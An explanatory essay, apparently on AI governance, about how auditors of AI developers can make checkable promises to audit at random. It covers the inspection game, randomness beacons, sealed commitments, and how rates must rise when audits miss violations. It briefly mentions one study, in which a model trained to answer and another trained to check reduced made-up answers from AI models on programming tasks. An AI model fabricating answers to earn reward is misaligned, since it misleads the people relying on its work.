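# Verifiable precommitment to random audit rates in AI oversight

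## What is a checkable promise to audit at random?

An auditor that cannot examine everything can examine a random part and announce beforehand how large that part will be. Tax authorities and campaign-finance regulators already choose some of their audits at random. In AI oversight, an auditor would promise each company building AI systems a stated chance of being audited, in a form that outsiders can check. This is called a verifiable precommitment to a random audit rate.

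Suppose an auditor covers six AI developers and promises that, every week of the year, each one has a 10% chance of an unannounced audit. Each developer gets its own draw each week, and no draw depends on earlier draws or on what earlier audits found.

With 52 weekly draws at 10%, a single developer would be audited 5.2 times a year on average, or about once every ten weeks. The actual number varies a good deal. The chance of going *n* weeks without an audit is 0.9 to the power *n*, which gives the following figures.

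| Period | Expected audits of one developer | Chance that this developer has none | Chance that at least one of the six has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.4 | 66% | 99.8% |
| 13 weeks | 1.3 | 25% | 83% |
| 26 weeks | 2.6 | 6.5% | 33% |
| 52 weeks | 5.2 | 0.4% | 2.5% |

It is therefore not unusual for any one developer to go a quarter without an audit, and in most quarters at least one of the six will. Even after twelve weeks without an audit, the chance of one in week thirteen is still 10%. If the promise were exactly five audits a year, a developer that had its fifth in September would know that it would not be audited again until January.

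The same arithmetic makes it hard to catch an auditor that breaks its promise. Suppose an outsider learns that a developer had three audits last year. An honest auditor working at 10% would do three or fewer in about 22% of years, compared with about 74% for an auditor that had halved its rate to 5%. Three audits are therefore some evidence of a broken promise, but far from proof. Pooling the counts for all six developers helps, since an honest auditor would go 13 weeks without auditing any of them only about three times in 10,000. But outsiders can pool the counts only if they hear about every audit, and much of what auditors do at AI companies is confidential. It makes more sense to check how the auditor chose its audits than to count them afterwards.

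### Audits, auditors and draws

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technology and claims, which assures others that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper separates *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from *evaluation*, which measures the properties of a system or company. An unannounced weekly visit suits verification better than evaluation, because an auditor could check in a day or two whether a developer keeps the logs it says it keeps, but could hardly assess the whole company in that time.

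The *audit rate* is the probability that the auditor audits a given unit. A unit can be a developer, a week or a single record. In the example, it is one developer in one week, so there are 312 units a year. The *draw* is the random selection of units to audit, and the *schedule* is the resulting list of audits. A *precommitment* is a promise about future audits that the auditor makes before it knows what it will later prefer to do.

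"Auditor" here covers three different kinds of body, and for each, someone might want the audit rate to fall. A regulator has legal powers, but legislators set its budget. In The Regulatory Review's *Random Audits and Regulatory Compliance*, Wood and Grose recount how the US Federal Election Commission randomly selected 10% of House of Representatives seats for audit after the 1976 elections. Of those audits, 43% found violations of the new campaign-finance rules. Members of Congress complained about the audits at oversight hearings, and Congress stopped funding the programme, so the commission could not have kept the rate up even if it had wanted to.

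An outside auditor is a private firm or non-profit organization, often hired by the company it audits. Outside auditing is now spreading in AI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., GovAI, September 2026) recommends that developers give independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents.

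The developer's internal team usually has the best access and the least independence. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can ship on time. An internal team can still promise a random audit rate and make the promise checkable with the same methods. Outsiders would have more reason to insist on the check, because the managers who want the product released may also decide the team's size.

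### Four things to check

California has made a public promise of this kind for years. Its Government Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), gives every lobbying firm a 25% chance of an audit and requires the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's campaign-finance regulator, to draw the firms at random in public in February of odd-numbered years. For February 12, 2025, the agenda in FPPC's *Audit Selection* (2025) called for drawing 121 of 482 lobbying firms and 209 of 837 lobbyist employers. That December, FPPC scheduled another draw of 176 of 704 political committees. Anyone can watch FPPC's recording of the February draw on YouTube and look up the results.

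These are quotas. The commission takes a quarter of the list and rounds to a whole number. A 10% quota of six developers would be 0.6 of a developer a week, so the auditor in the example draws for each developer separately.

The commission, however, mostly does not carry out the audits itself. It selects the entities, and the Franchise Tax Board, the state's tax agency, audits them, according to the board's *Political reform audit*. A Californian who has read the statute and watched the recording knows the rate and has seen the draw, but can't tell from the recording whether the board finished all 121 audits or how thorough they were.

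Someone relying on the promise to the six AI developers would likewise want to check four separate claims:

1. The auditor fixed the rate in advance.
2. The draw followed that rate.
3. The auditor carried out every audit that was drawn.
4. Those audits were thorough.

People easily confuse these four claims, because in ordinary speech "they audit 10% at random" asserts all of them. An auditor can satisfy any one of them and still fail the next. It might announce a 10% rate and then pick its targets by hand, draw them at random but skip the inconvenient visits, or make every visit without inspecting anything.

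An honest auditor benefits from a checkable draw because it can then show that its selections were fair. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* starts from reports that the US tax authority had picked both James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former officials whom Donald Trump disliked, for a rare type of audit that is supposed to be random. The odds of being selected were roughly one in 20,000 to 30,000. It may have been coincidence, since Trump disliked many people and some of them were bound to be picked eventually. But the selection process was closed, so the agency could not show the public that it had drawn the names fairly. An auditor of AI developers that picked the same developer three weeks in a row would face the same suspicion. At a 10% audit rate, a given developer has a one in a thousand chance of being picked in all three of any given three weeks,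 but across six developers and a full year such a run is not especially rare.

### Beacons, hashes and sealed commitments

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes fresh, unpredictable random numbers at fixed times. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype that NIST operates. The prototype posts a block of 512 random bits every 60 seconds, with a sequence number, a time stamp and a digital signature. Each block is linked to the one before it, so even NIST could not alter an old number without someone noticing. Auditing was part of the motive from the beginning. NIST credits the cryptographer Ron Rivest with pointing out that public randomness could be valuable for auditing voting machines.

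With a beacon, the auditor could announce that it will take the number published at noon each Sunday, use a fixed public rule to convert it into a number from 0 to 99 for each developer, and audit every developer whose number is below 10. Anyone could repeat the calculation. *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, a master's thesis from the University of Chile, presents a working prototype of a similar system, built with Chile's national audit office, the Contraloría General. The prototype produces random selections along with the data outsiders need to check them.

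The developers can also repeat the calculation behind the Sunday draw. By five past twelve they would know who was getting a visit, and the audit would no longer be unannounced. The auditor needs a way to fix the schedule now and reveal it later.

One ingredient is a *hash*, a short string of fixed length calculated from a digital file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. For a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a hash. If the auditor publishes the hash of a document today and releases the document next year, anyone can confirm that it is the same document.

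A plain hash does not hide much when there are few possibilities to try. Educated Guesswork points out that there are only a billion possible nine-digit US social security numbers, so anyone who knows a taxpayer's name can hash it with each number and look for a match. Each of the six developers is either on this week's schedule or not, so there are only 64 possible schedules. A developer could hash all 64 in well under a second and see which one matches the hash the auditor had published.

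A *sealed commitment* closes this gap. It is a published code that fixes a hidden value, so that the auditor can reveal the value later but cannot change it. In the simplest version, the auditor hashes the schedule together with a long secret random number. Outsiders who don't know the number can no longer find the schedule by trying all 64 possibilities. At the end of the week, the auditor releases the schedule and the number, and anyone can recompute the code to check them. The auditor can still refuse to release them, or turn out to have committed to something that isn't a valid schedule, but outsiders would at least see that it had done so.

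Sealing a schedule does not make it random, since the auditor could have written it by hand beforehand. Designers therefore combine a sealed secret with public randomness. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) gives the example of airport security officers who select passengers for extra screening. The agency seals a secret number, then someone rolls dice in public, and the selection depends on both. Because the agency must choose its number before the roll, it cannot pick one that cancels out the dice, and a passenger can later verify that the selection was random.

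### How far cryptography reaches

These tools are most useful for checking the second claim, that the draw followed the rate. Anyone can recompute the result if the list and the rule are fixed and nobody controlled the random number. The list deserves as much care as the number. Educated Guesswork acknowledges that the tax authority could protect a friend by leaving him off the list in its own design for auditing taxpayers, which conceals their names. With six publicly known developers, an omission would be noticed immediately. Omissions become a concern again if the auditor draws individual records from inside a company, because the company then supplies the list.

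Cryptography is useful for the first claim but not essential, because the rate doesn't need to be secret. A statute or a dated public statement fixes the rate well enough, as in California.

An opened schedule only partly lets an outsider check the third claim. It shows which audits were due, but not whether they took place. Educated Guesswork acknowledges that an agency could cheat by not auditing someone it has drawn. The developer would know, but would have little reason to complain.

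Cryptography cannot guarantee that an audit is thorough, because that depends on what the inspectors do once they are on site. Technical proposals tend to assume thoroughness. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking AI training runs at random, uses commitments so that the company training the model cannot alter its evidence unnoticed after submitting the commitment code for it. Its trust assumptions include an honest majority of checkers and a company that keeps the evidence available.

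### Two ways for a promise to fail

An auditor would bind itself like this because of two problems, and both get worse when auditing works.

The first problem is that the auditor will later want to save effort. Suppose all six developers follow the rules because they expect audits. The auditor then carries out about 31 audits a year and finds nothing. Each audit takes staff time and uses up some goodwill. By the morning of a visit, the developer has already behaved well or badly, so cancelling seems to save effort without changing the developer's behavior. But if developers come to expect cancellations, they lose their reason to comply. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. A public, checkable promise addresses it directly if someone notices when the auditor skips a visit and the auditor faces consequences for being noticed.

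The second problem is declining attention after clean results. The auditor still carries out every audit but looks less hard, accepting a summary where it once asked for the logs. It may sincerely believe that a developer with a *clean record*, meaning a run of audits that found no violation, needs less scrutiny. Unlike *silence*, a run of weeks in which no audit took place, a clean record does provide some evidence about the developer. But the auditor's confidence can grow faster than the evidence on any one company. After a year, each developer has had about five audits, while the auditor's staff have done 31 in a row without finding anything. A fixed rate guarantees that they will carry out the next audit, but it doesn't control how carefully they read the files.

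## Why would an auditor who promised to audit stop doing it?

An auditor can promise in good faith to audit and still prefer, in almost any given week, to skip the audit. The *inspection game* shows why. In it, an inspector chooses whether to check and an inspectee chooses whether to break a rule.

### The inspection game

Here is a version for one developer in one week, with invented numbers. The developer gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 23 from a detected one. The auditor loses 1 by auditing. It loses 20 from an undetected violation, because it cares about the harm or will be blamed for it. For simplicity, this version assumes that an audit always catches a violation early enough to prevent the harm.

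| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | Developer 0, auditor −1 | Developer −23, auditor −1 |
| Auditor skips | Developer 0, auditor 0 | Developer +2, auditor −20 |

No square of this table is stable. If the auditor never audited, the developer would violate every week. The auditor would then want to audit every week, so the developer would comply, and the auditor would have no reason to keep auditing.

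Whether the developer breaks the rules depends on the audit rate. If the auditor audits with probability *p*, a violation gives the developer an average payoff of 2 × (1 − *p*) − 23 × *p*, or 2 − 25*p*. This reaches zero at *p* = 2/(2 + 23), or 8%. Above this rate, called the *deterrence threshold*, the developer loses on average by breaking the rules.

If the developer violates with probability *q*, the auditor loses 20*q* on average by skipping the audit and 1 by auditing. These losses are equal when *q* is 5%. Without a binding promise, the game therefore has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), in which the auditor audits 8% of the time and the developer violates 5% of the time. The auditor then loses an average of 1 a week, with 0.08 from audits and 0.92 from missed violations. With six developers, it would miss about 14 violations a year.

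Now suppose the auditor can bind itself to a 10% rate. The developer would lose 0.5 on average by committing a violation, so it complies, and the auditor's only loss is 0.1 a week from the audits.

| Auditor's policy toward one developer | Audit rate | How often the developer violates | Auditor's average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No binding promise | 8% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Binding promise | 10% | Never | 0.10 |
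| Promise slips, and the developer knows | 5% | Every week | 19.05 |
| Audit every week | 100% | Never | 1.00 |

The binding promise barely adds to the auditor's workload, but it cuts the loss by nine-tenths because the developer can rely on the audit rate. The developer is no worse off, since its average payoff is zero with or without the promise.

Higher penalties are a poor substitute for commitment. If a detected violation cost the developer 46 instead of 23, the threshold would fall to about 4%, and an auditor that could bind itself would need only about half as many audits. Without commitment, the auditor would also audit less, but the developer would still violate 5% of the time, because that figure depends only on the auditor's own costs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trade-off in training two AI models, one to solve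 problems and the other to decide which answers to check. Stronger penalties discouraged bad answers but also weakened the incentive to check. Adjusting both models' rewards throughout training cut made-up answers on programming tasks by as much as 52%. An auditor of companies rarely has anyone who can adjust its rewards from week to week.

### Why each audit looks wasted

Once the developers believe in the 10% rate and comply, each visit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1, and the auditor almost certainly finds nothing. The auditor can quietly cancel a visit without changing the developers' beliefs or behavior, and can apply the same reasoning to every visit.

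Economists call a plan like the 10% promise *time-inconsistent*. The auditor benefits from promising the audits, but when the time comes it would prefer not to do them. If developers conclude that the auditor cancels every second visit, they will put the real rate at 5% and expect a violation to earn 0.75 on average. At that rate, a developer that violated every week until an audit caught it would last 20 weeks on average, gaining 38 from the 19 undetected violations and then losing 23.

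An auditor would stop because it decides one visit at a time or assumes that nobody will find out. Halving the rate for all six developers saves about 16 a year, which is less than the loss from one undetected violation, so an auditor that considered the whole year would never do it.

Arms-control researchers noticed early on how much an inspector could gain by committing first. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of disarmament in the 1960s. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler analyzed a game in which the inspector announces its random strategy and sticks to it, now called *inspector leadership*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes the inspector as using a "roulette wheel" or similar device that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. The inspector uses the same probability as it would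 without commitment, or slightly more, but the inspectee now complies instead of sometimes cheating. The 10% promise works the same way, since it is two percentage points above the 8% threshold. Only the inspector can lead, because an inspectee that is supposed to obey the law can hardly announce how often it plans to break it.

In von Stengel's version, the inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the inspectee can count them. The inspectee complies until the inspections run out, then violates in every period left, up to the number of violations it had planned. A fixed quota of five audits a year would have the same weakness, which independent weekly draws avoid.

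Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and noted that various international safeguards systems already announced their procedures in advance. But these models assume the inspector's announcement is credible, so they explain why an auditor would want to bind itself but not how it could.

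Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits only people who report income below a set level. With lump-sum taxes and fines, the cutoff rule was the cheapest way to get honest reports. But if everyone reports honestly, the authority audits only people whose low incomes are real, so it has little reason to keep auditing. According to later work by the economists Peter Achim and Jan Knoepfle, Reinganum and Wilde also showed that full compliance is impossible in a one-off encounter unless the authority can commit to its audits.

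### Skipped random audits leave no trace

Most auditors deal with the same companies year after year, so a company could punish a lax auditor by becoming lax itself. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, asked whether that threat can replace a binding promise. In their model, one company continually works to stay compliant. Its effort has lasting effects, but it sometimes falls out of compliance even when it does its best. The company knows whether it is compliant and reports this to an inspector, who can check only by paying for an inspection and can fine the company up to a limit. If the company stops trying, the inspector suffers a large loss.

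They found that the threat works as long as the company knows when each inspection is due. If both sides expect an inspector on March 1 and nobody turns up, the company concludes that the inspector has stopped paying attention, and it stops trying. The inspector foresees this, so it turns up even though it already knows what it will find.

When inspection dates are random, a company that sees no inspector on March 1 cannot tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or never planned one. Achim and Knoepfle prove that, as a result, an inspector who can't commit gains nothing from randomness. An inspector who chooses at random among several dates must like them all equally, or they would pick their favorite. The inspector could therefore always visit on the earliest date at the same expected cost, and Achim and Knoepfle show that the company would still have enough reason to comply. The best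 policy for such an inspector is a regular, predictable cycle of visits.

The one-week game is consistent with this. An auditor that visited every developer every week, in full view, would stop all violations and lose 1 per developer. An auditor that audits at random without commitment also loses 1.

When the inspector can commit to an inspection policy, random inspection costs strictly less than the best predictable schedule. One reason is that a company that knows the inspection date can neglect problems and fix them in time. The other reason involves self-reporting. To stop a company from hiding a problem until just before a visit, a predictable inspector has to impose larger fines for problems admitted later in the cycle. Those fines leave a compliant company worse off on average, so it has less to lose if an inspection catches it lying.

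Random inspection's advantage over predictable inspection grows as compliance becomes easier to gain and lose. In the limit, where compliance today doesn't predict compliance tomorrow, the cost of predictable inspection rises without bound, while the cost of random inspection falls to a fixed level. AI developers have some obligations that take a long time to meet and others that they can meet quickly. A company that never trained its staff in security can't fix that overnight, but one that had switched off its logging could switch it back on the evening before a scheduled visit. The auditor badly needs surprise when checking logs, access controls and similar measures, so it needs a way to commit to random inspection.

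*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different setup, in which a regulator sets pollution standards for a firm whose technology it can't see without inspecting. Random inspection improves the regulator's best outcome only if the regulator can commit both to the inspections and to the standards it will set afterwards. Part of the benefit comes from rewarding truthful firms with a looser standard, and once the inspection is over the regulator would rather not give the reward. Ahmadzadeh adds that promises involving chance are particularly hard to enforce in court, because it is difficult to verify that someone broke them.

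The running example has a similar weak point, since it assumes the full penalty of 23 will be imposed. If the auditor or its superiors settled for half of that, the deterrence threshold would rise to about 15%, and the 10% audit rate would no longer deter anyone, even if the auditor drew its audits honestly.

### Large pools and public dice

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two solutions. One is to have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out. The other, which suits an inspector that oversees many companies, is to inspect a fixed share of them at all times and publish the results. No company knows when it will be inspected, but all of them can see that the inspector is still inspecting. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database, for example, listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the 12 months up to April 2021.

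AI has only a few large developers, and the researchers expected random inspection to be "much harder to sustain" in such industries when they wrote *Relational enforcement*, an earlier working version of their paper (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021; Achim published it under the name Wagner). Their example was Boeing. By 2018 the US aviation regulator had let the company certify nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX then killed 346 people. The regulator delegated its checks openly rather than secretly skipping them, but the case shows how far oversight of a dominant company can shrink while nothing seems to be going wrong.

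The working paper also considers the remedy closest to a checkable draw, a *public randomization device*, which is a source of chance that both sides can observe. If a public random number determined the inspection dates, the company would know when the inspector had skipped one. Wagner and Knoepfle accept this in theory but doubt it would work in practice. They consider using natural events, such as sunspots, or lotteries that the two sides run together, like a joint coin toss, but find such elaborate methods implausible for an inspector and a company dealing at arm's length. They think an impartial third party is the most convincing source of randomness.

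Some of this doubt looks dated, because California's campaign-finance regulator draws names in public and NIST's prototype randomness beacon posts a new random number every minute, so neither side has to watch the sun or toss a coin. Wagner and Knoepfle were right, though, that few inspectors work this way. In their model, the inspection happens the instant the number appears, so the model leaves out the problem that a company can read a public number and prepare for the visit.

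### Counting audits is not enough

A year's count of audits is only weak evidence of a broken promise, as a formal test shows. Suppose the auditor secretly halves its rate for one developer from 10% to 5%, which is below the deterrence threshold, so the developer again stands to gain from violating. A statistician who knows exactly how many audits this developer had could test whether the number is suspiciously low.

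At the usual 5% significance level, the test may wrongly flag an honest auditor at most 5% of the time. An honest auditor carries out at most one audit in about 2.8% of years and at most two in about 9.7%, so the statistician can raise the alarm only when a year has one audit or none. An auditor that has halved its rate carries out that few in about 26% of years, so it goes undetected in nearly three years out of four.

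More data improves the test slowly. It detects the halved rate about 58% of the time with two years of counts and about 74% with three. By then, the developer has been better off violating for three years. The auditor also doesn't need to halve the rate, since 7% is already below the threshold. A year of counts would reveal a drop to 7% only about 11% of the time.

If an auditor halves the audit rate for all six developers, a test on the year's total number of audits detects the change about 96% of the time. This is the large-pool remedy on a small scale, and it suggests that six developers with weekly draws are not too few for it to work, as long as someone publishes the total. But if the auditor halves the rate for only one developer, the total changes little, and the test detects the change about 11% of the time. Testing each developer separately creates a different problem, because an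 honest auditor then has about a 16% chance of failing at least one of the year's six tests.

The count is therefore weakest against favoritism, which outsiders might worry about most with a handful of powerful companies. Outsiders have to infer the auditor's behavior from a few weeks of visits, and the number of visits in that time depends partly on luck. If they could see which visits the draw had selected, a single missing visit would prove that the auditor hadn't followed the draw.

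### When good behavior puts the auditor to sleep

So far the auditor has cared about the harm that violations cause. Many auditors will care at least as much about their fees. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled private AI regulators licensed by a government. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that doesn't has no chance. Companies see their regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their most successful peers.

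If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, a good regulator earns nothing from its investment in oversight, because the companies it oversees behave safely. Regulators learn to skip the investment, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis, which let new risks go largely unnoticed.

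In this model, companies can see exactly how hard the regulator is trying, but oversight still decays because the regulator's pay depends on finding violations. Transparency about effort would therefore not stop an auditor with that kind of contract from cutting back. Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives*, under which the government pays every regulator by default and takes the money back from those that missed an unsafe company. In their simulations, this kept many regulators investing, although some still grew complacent. The scheme also requires a government that can discover what its regulators missed, which shifts part of the detection problem to the government. The model also assumes that companies know how good their regulator is, which may be optimistic for new testing methods.

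An auditor with no financial stake can also slacken because it believes its own results. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies an overseer, such as a donor giving aid to a government, that repeatedly decides whether to approve resources for an agent. There are no fines. The overseer inspects only when it wants to learn something, and its decisions depend only on how much it currently trusts the agent.

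In the equilibrium where the relationship lasts, the overseer stops inspecting for a while after every passed inspection, because it has just seen that all is well and would learn little from another inspection. The agent knows this and makes no effort. Achim and Knoepfle call this phase "blind trust". The overseer's trust then declines until it starts inspecting at random, at a constant rate, and the agent begins to make some effort again. If the agent passes, another period without inspections begins. If it fails, it loses its approval and has to work at full effort until it passes a new inspection, which is held at a predictable date.

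The overseer stops inspecting because it rightly trusts the agent on the day of an inspection, but that trust removes the agent's reason to keep trying. The paper compares this to the US workplace safety agency, which specified a minimum break of two years between inspections. Cheaper inspections do not reliably solve the problem. In some cases, they make the overseer inspect so readily that the agent gains too little from the relationship to make an effort.

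If an auditor relaxed after good results, an AI developer that had just passed an audit would be in the agent's position. The weekly 10% draw prevents this because it ignores what earlier audits found. Achim and Knoepfle note that an overseer able to commit would do better than the one in their model. In the version where the relationship continues, that overseer would inspect at a fixed rate, the agent would always make an effort, and the overseer would keep inspecting even though it already knew what it would find.

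## What should be drawn, and at what rate?

The auditor in the running example draws developer-weeks. It could instead draw one company a year, a data center, a training run, or a single session in which an AI agent works on a task. The choice of unit affects how much outsiders can learn from the draw and how high the rate has to be.

### Companies, weeks or records

If the auditor drew one of the six developers each January and audited it thoroughly that year, each developer would have a 17% chance of being audited. But as soon as the result was public, the other five would know they were safe until the next January. Outsiders would also learn very little about whether the auditor was drawing honestly. Under honest draws, a given developer has a 40% chance of escaping for five years in a row. If the auditor secretly always spared one favorite, outsiders would have to wait 17 years before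 the chance of honest draws missing that developer every year fell below 5%.

Weekly draws give 312 units a year instead of six, and every developer faces a new draw each week. If a developer has no warning, its audited weeks are also a fair sample of all its weeks, so auditors can infer something from them about the unaudited weeks. An audit of one company, by contrast, provides little evidence about five others with different managers and systems.

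Individual records give much larger samples. If an auditor checks 300 agent sessions chosen at random from 100 million and finds no violation, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the sessions contain one. But 1% would still be a million sessions. Sampling records is much better at detecting frequent violations than rare ones. If the auditor checks one session in a thousand, it has a 95% chance of catching a violation that occurs in 3,000 sessions at least once, but only a 1% chance if the violation occurs in ten.

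The table compares a 10% rate for different units, using invented numbers for the six developers together.

| Unit | Units a year | Checks a year at 10% | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 6 | 0.6 | The companies not drawn |
| One developer for one week | 312 | 31 | Short violations between visits |
| One data center for one week | 1,248 | 125 | Violations not tied to a building |
| One large training run | 18 | 1.8 | Most of the runs |
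| One agent session | 100 million | 10 million | Sessions missing from the logs |

Drawing data centers at random makes sense for rules about a place, such as who may enter a server room. Large training runs are few and important, so an auditor would do better to cover all of them and draw the moments to check within each one. Auditing 10% of agent sessions would be far too expensive unless software did the checking.

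A promise of "10%" therefore means little until the auditor says what unit it applies to. If each of a developer's four data centers had an independent 10% chance of a visit each week, the developer would have a 34% chance of at least one visit that week.

### From the threshold to the audit rate

The 8% deterrence threshold in the running example assumes that an audit always catches a violation, but real audits miss some. If the audit rate is *p* and an audit catches a violation in progress with probability *d*, the developer is caught with probability *pd*. A violation is no longer worthwhile when *pd* exceeds 8%.

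More generally, if the developer gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *L* from a detected one, the audit rate has to exceed *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *L*)).

| Chance that an audit catches the violation | Audit rate needed | Audits a year for six developers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 25 |
| 80% | 10% | 31 |
| 50% | 16% | 50 |
| 25% | 32% | 100 |

The promised 10% rate is therefore enough only if audits catch more than 80% of violations. If they catch half, the developer faces a 5% chance of detection, which is too low to deter violations. If they catch less than 8%, even weekly audits won't deter them.

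An auditor with weak audits can improve them or run them more often. Suppose a one-day visit catches 30% of violations and a three-day visit catches 80%. For the same chance of catching a violation, the auditor could visit each developer at a weekly rate of about 27% with the short visits or 10% with the long ones. These take nearly the same auditing time, 0.27 and 0.30 days per developer per week. An auditor choosing between them should compare the cost per violation caught and the disruption to the developer.

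A violation that lasts *k* weeks is subject to *k* draws, so the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*k*.

| Length of violation | 10% rate, perfect audits | 10% rate, audits catch half | 16% rate, audits catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 4 weeks | 34% | 19% | 28% |
| 13 weeks | 75% | 49% | 66% |
| 26 weeks | 94% | 74% | 89% |
| 52 weeks | 99.6% | 93% | 99% |

At a 10% audit rate, the auditor misses a one-week violation nine times out of ten, even if every audit is perfect. The rate still deters the violation in the example because the developer stands to lose more than eleven times what it could gain. If a developer could do serious damage in one week, or gain too much for any realistic penalty to outweigh, the auditor would need continuous monitoring instead.

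Reading old records can make short violations easier to catch. If the auditor reads the last 13 weeks of logs at every visit, any of 13 draws can expose a one-week violation, instead of just one, and the chance of catching it rises from 10% to 75%. The deterrence threshold for a single one-week violation would fall to about 0.6% a week. The auditor would often arrive too late to prevent the harm, and the method works only if the developer can't rewrite its logs without being detected.

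The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the problem. Suppose instead that the auditor's methods always reveal half of violations and never reveal the other half. At a 10% rate, the chance of catching a random 26-week violation would then be 47% rather than 74%, and more audits could not raise it above 50%. A developer that knew the methods would choose a violation they can't reveal.

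### Why a yearly quota leaves safe weeks

A fixed quota of five audits a year costs about the same as a 10% chance of an audit each week and is easier to budget for, but after the fifth audit the developer is safe from audits for the rest of the year. If the auditor picks five of the 52 weeks, with every combination equally likely, the fifth audit falls in week 44 on average, leaving nearly eight safe weeks. The developer gets at least one safe week in about nine years out of ten.

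A quota also makes the risk of an audit uneven before the quota runs out. A developer that has had only one audit by the end of September knows that four more must come in the last 13 weeks, so its weekly chance of an audit has risen to 31%. The auditor is then putting in far more effort than it needs to deter a violation, while in a year with early audits it has none left for December.

The auditor can reduce the problem by holding audits back. Von Stengel derives the best way to do this in a game of limited inspections that extends Melvin Dresher's. An inspector with a single inspection is equally likely to use it in each period before the last, and more likely to use it in the last period if there is a penalty for being caught.

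His formula gives a 6.4% chance of an audit in the first week, for five audits in 52 weeks and the penalty and gain from the running example. The auditor starts below 8% because a developer that still hopes for a safe week later has something to lose by being caught now. Under this strategy, the developer has a safe week at the end of only about one year in five. This is much better than picking the weeks evenly, but a constant weekly chance leaves no safe weeks.

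Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency, backed by a public source of randomness, instead of a fixed number of inspections. This would make the auditor's workload uneven. At 10%, the auditor of six developers expects 31 audits a year but should be ready for anywhere from about 21 to 42. About once a year, it will have to audit three or more developers in the same week. An auditor without enough staff for such a week would be unable to keep its promise.

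### Why not visit at regular intervals?

Regular visits are predictable, but they are simpler, and many safety regulators use them. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when regular or random timing is best. In their model, a company's quality switches between high and low at random times, and effort makes high quality more likely. The regulator commits to an inspection policy at the start and publishes what each inspection finds. There are no fines, but the company wants a good reputation.

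Effort today pays off only if quality is still high when an inspector comes, so a distant inspection motivates less than a near one. An inspection *T* years away has weight e^(−*aT*), where *a* is the company's discount rate plus the speed at which quality changes. The company makes full effort if the expected weight of its next inspection is always at least *q*, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the cost of effort.

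With regular visits, the weight is lowest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. The interval therefore can't be longer than ln(1/*q*)/*a*, which makes the visits more frequent than necessary at every other time. If the inspector instead comes at random at a constant rate of *m* visits a year, the weight is always *m*/(*m* + *a*), and a rate of *aq*/(1 − *q*) is enough. With *a* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, regular inspections would have to come 1.44 times a year, while random inspections would have to come only once a year on average.

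Regular visits are best when the regulator mainly wants information, because it learns little from an inspection soon after the last one. If it wants both information and effort, the best policy can begin with what Varas and colleagues call a "holiday", a fixed time after an inspection when the company gets no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some companies and moves the others to a list from which it draws at a constant rate.

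The company keeps making an effort during the inspection holiday because quality is persistent, so neglect would still show at the next inspection. A holiday would therefore suit staff training but not logging, which a developer can quickly switch off and on. An auditor might reasonably test a new model's capabilities on a set date and keep random visits for logs and access controls.

Air pollution in the United States provides evidence of how people behave when they know the monitoring dates. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate pollution only every sixth day, and it publishes each year's calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on measured and unmeasured days. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on measured days, a gap about as large as the difference between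 weekdays and weekends.

The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and it almost disappeared when the county's air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap around sites that measured every sixth day disappeared after the monitor was retired. Local governments seem to have contributed. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less, on a monitoring day.

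The study compares a known calendar with daily measurement, not with a random calendar, so it can't show how much of the gap random dates would remove. The average gap is also small. But an AI developer could respond to a known date much more easily than a county could, because the developer controls its own systems, while a county's air depends on many factories and drivers who would have to act together.

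### A random schedule has to stay private

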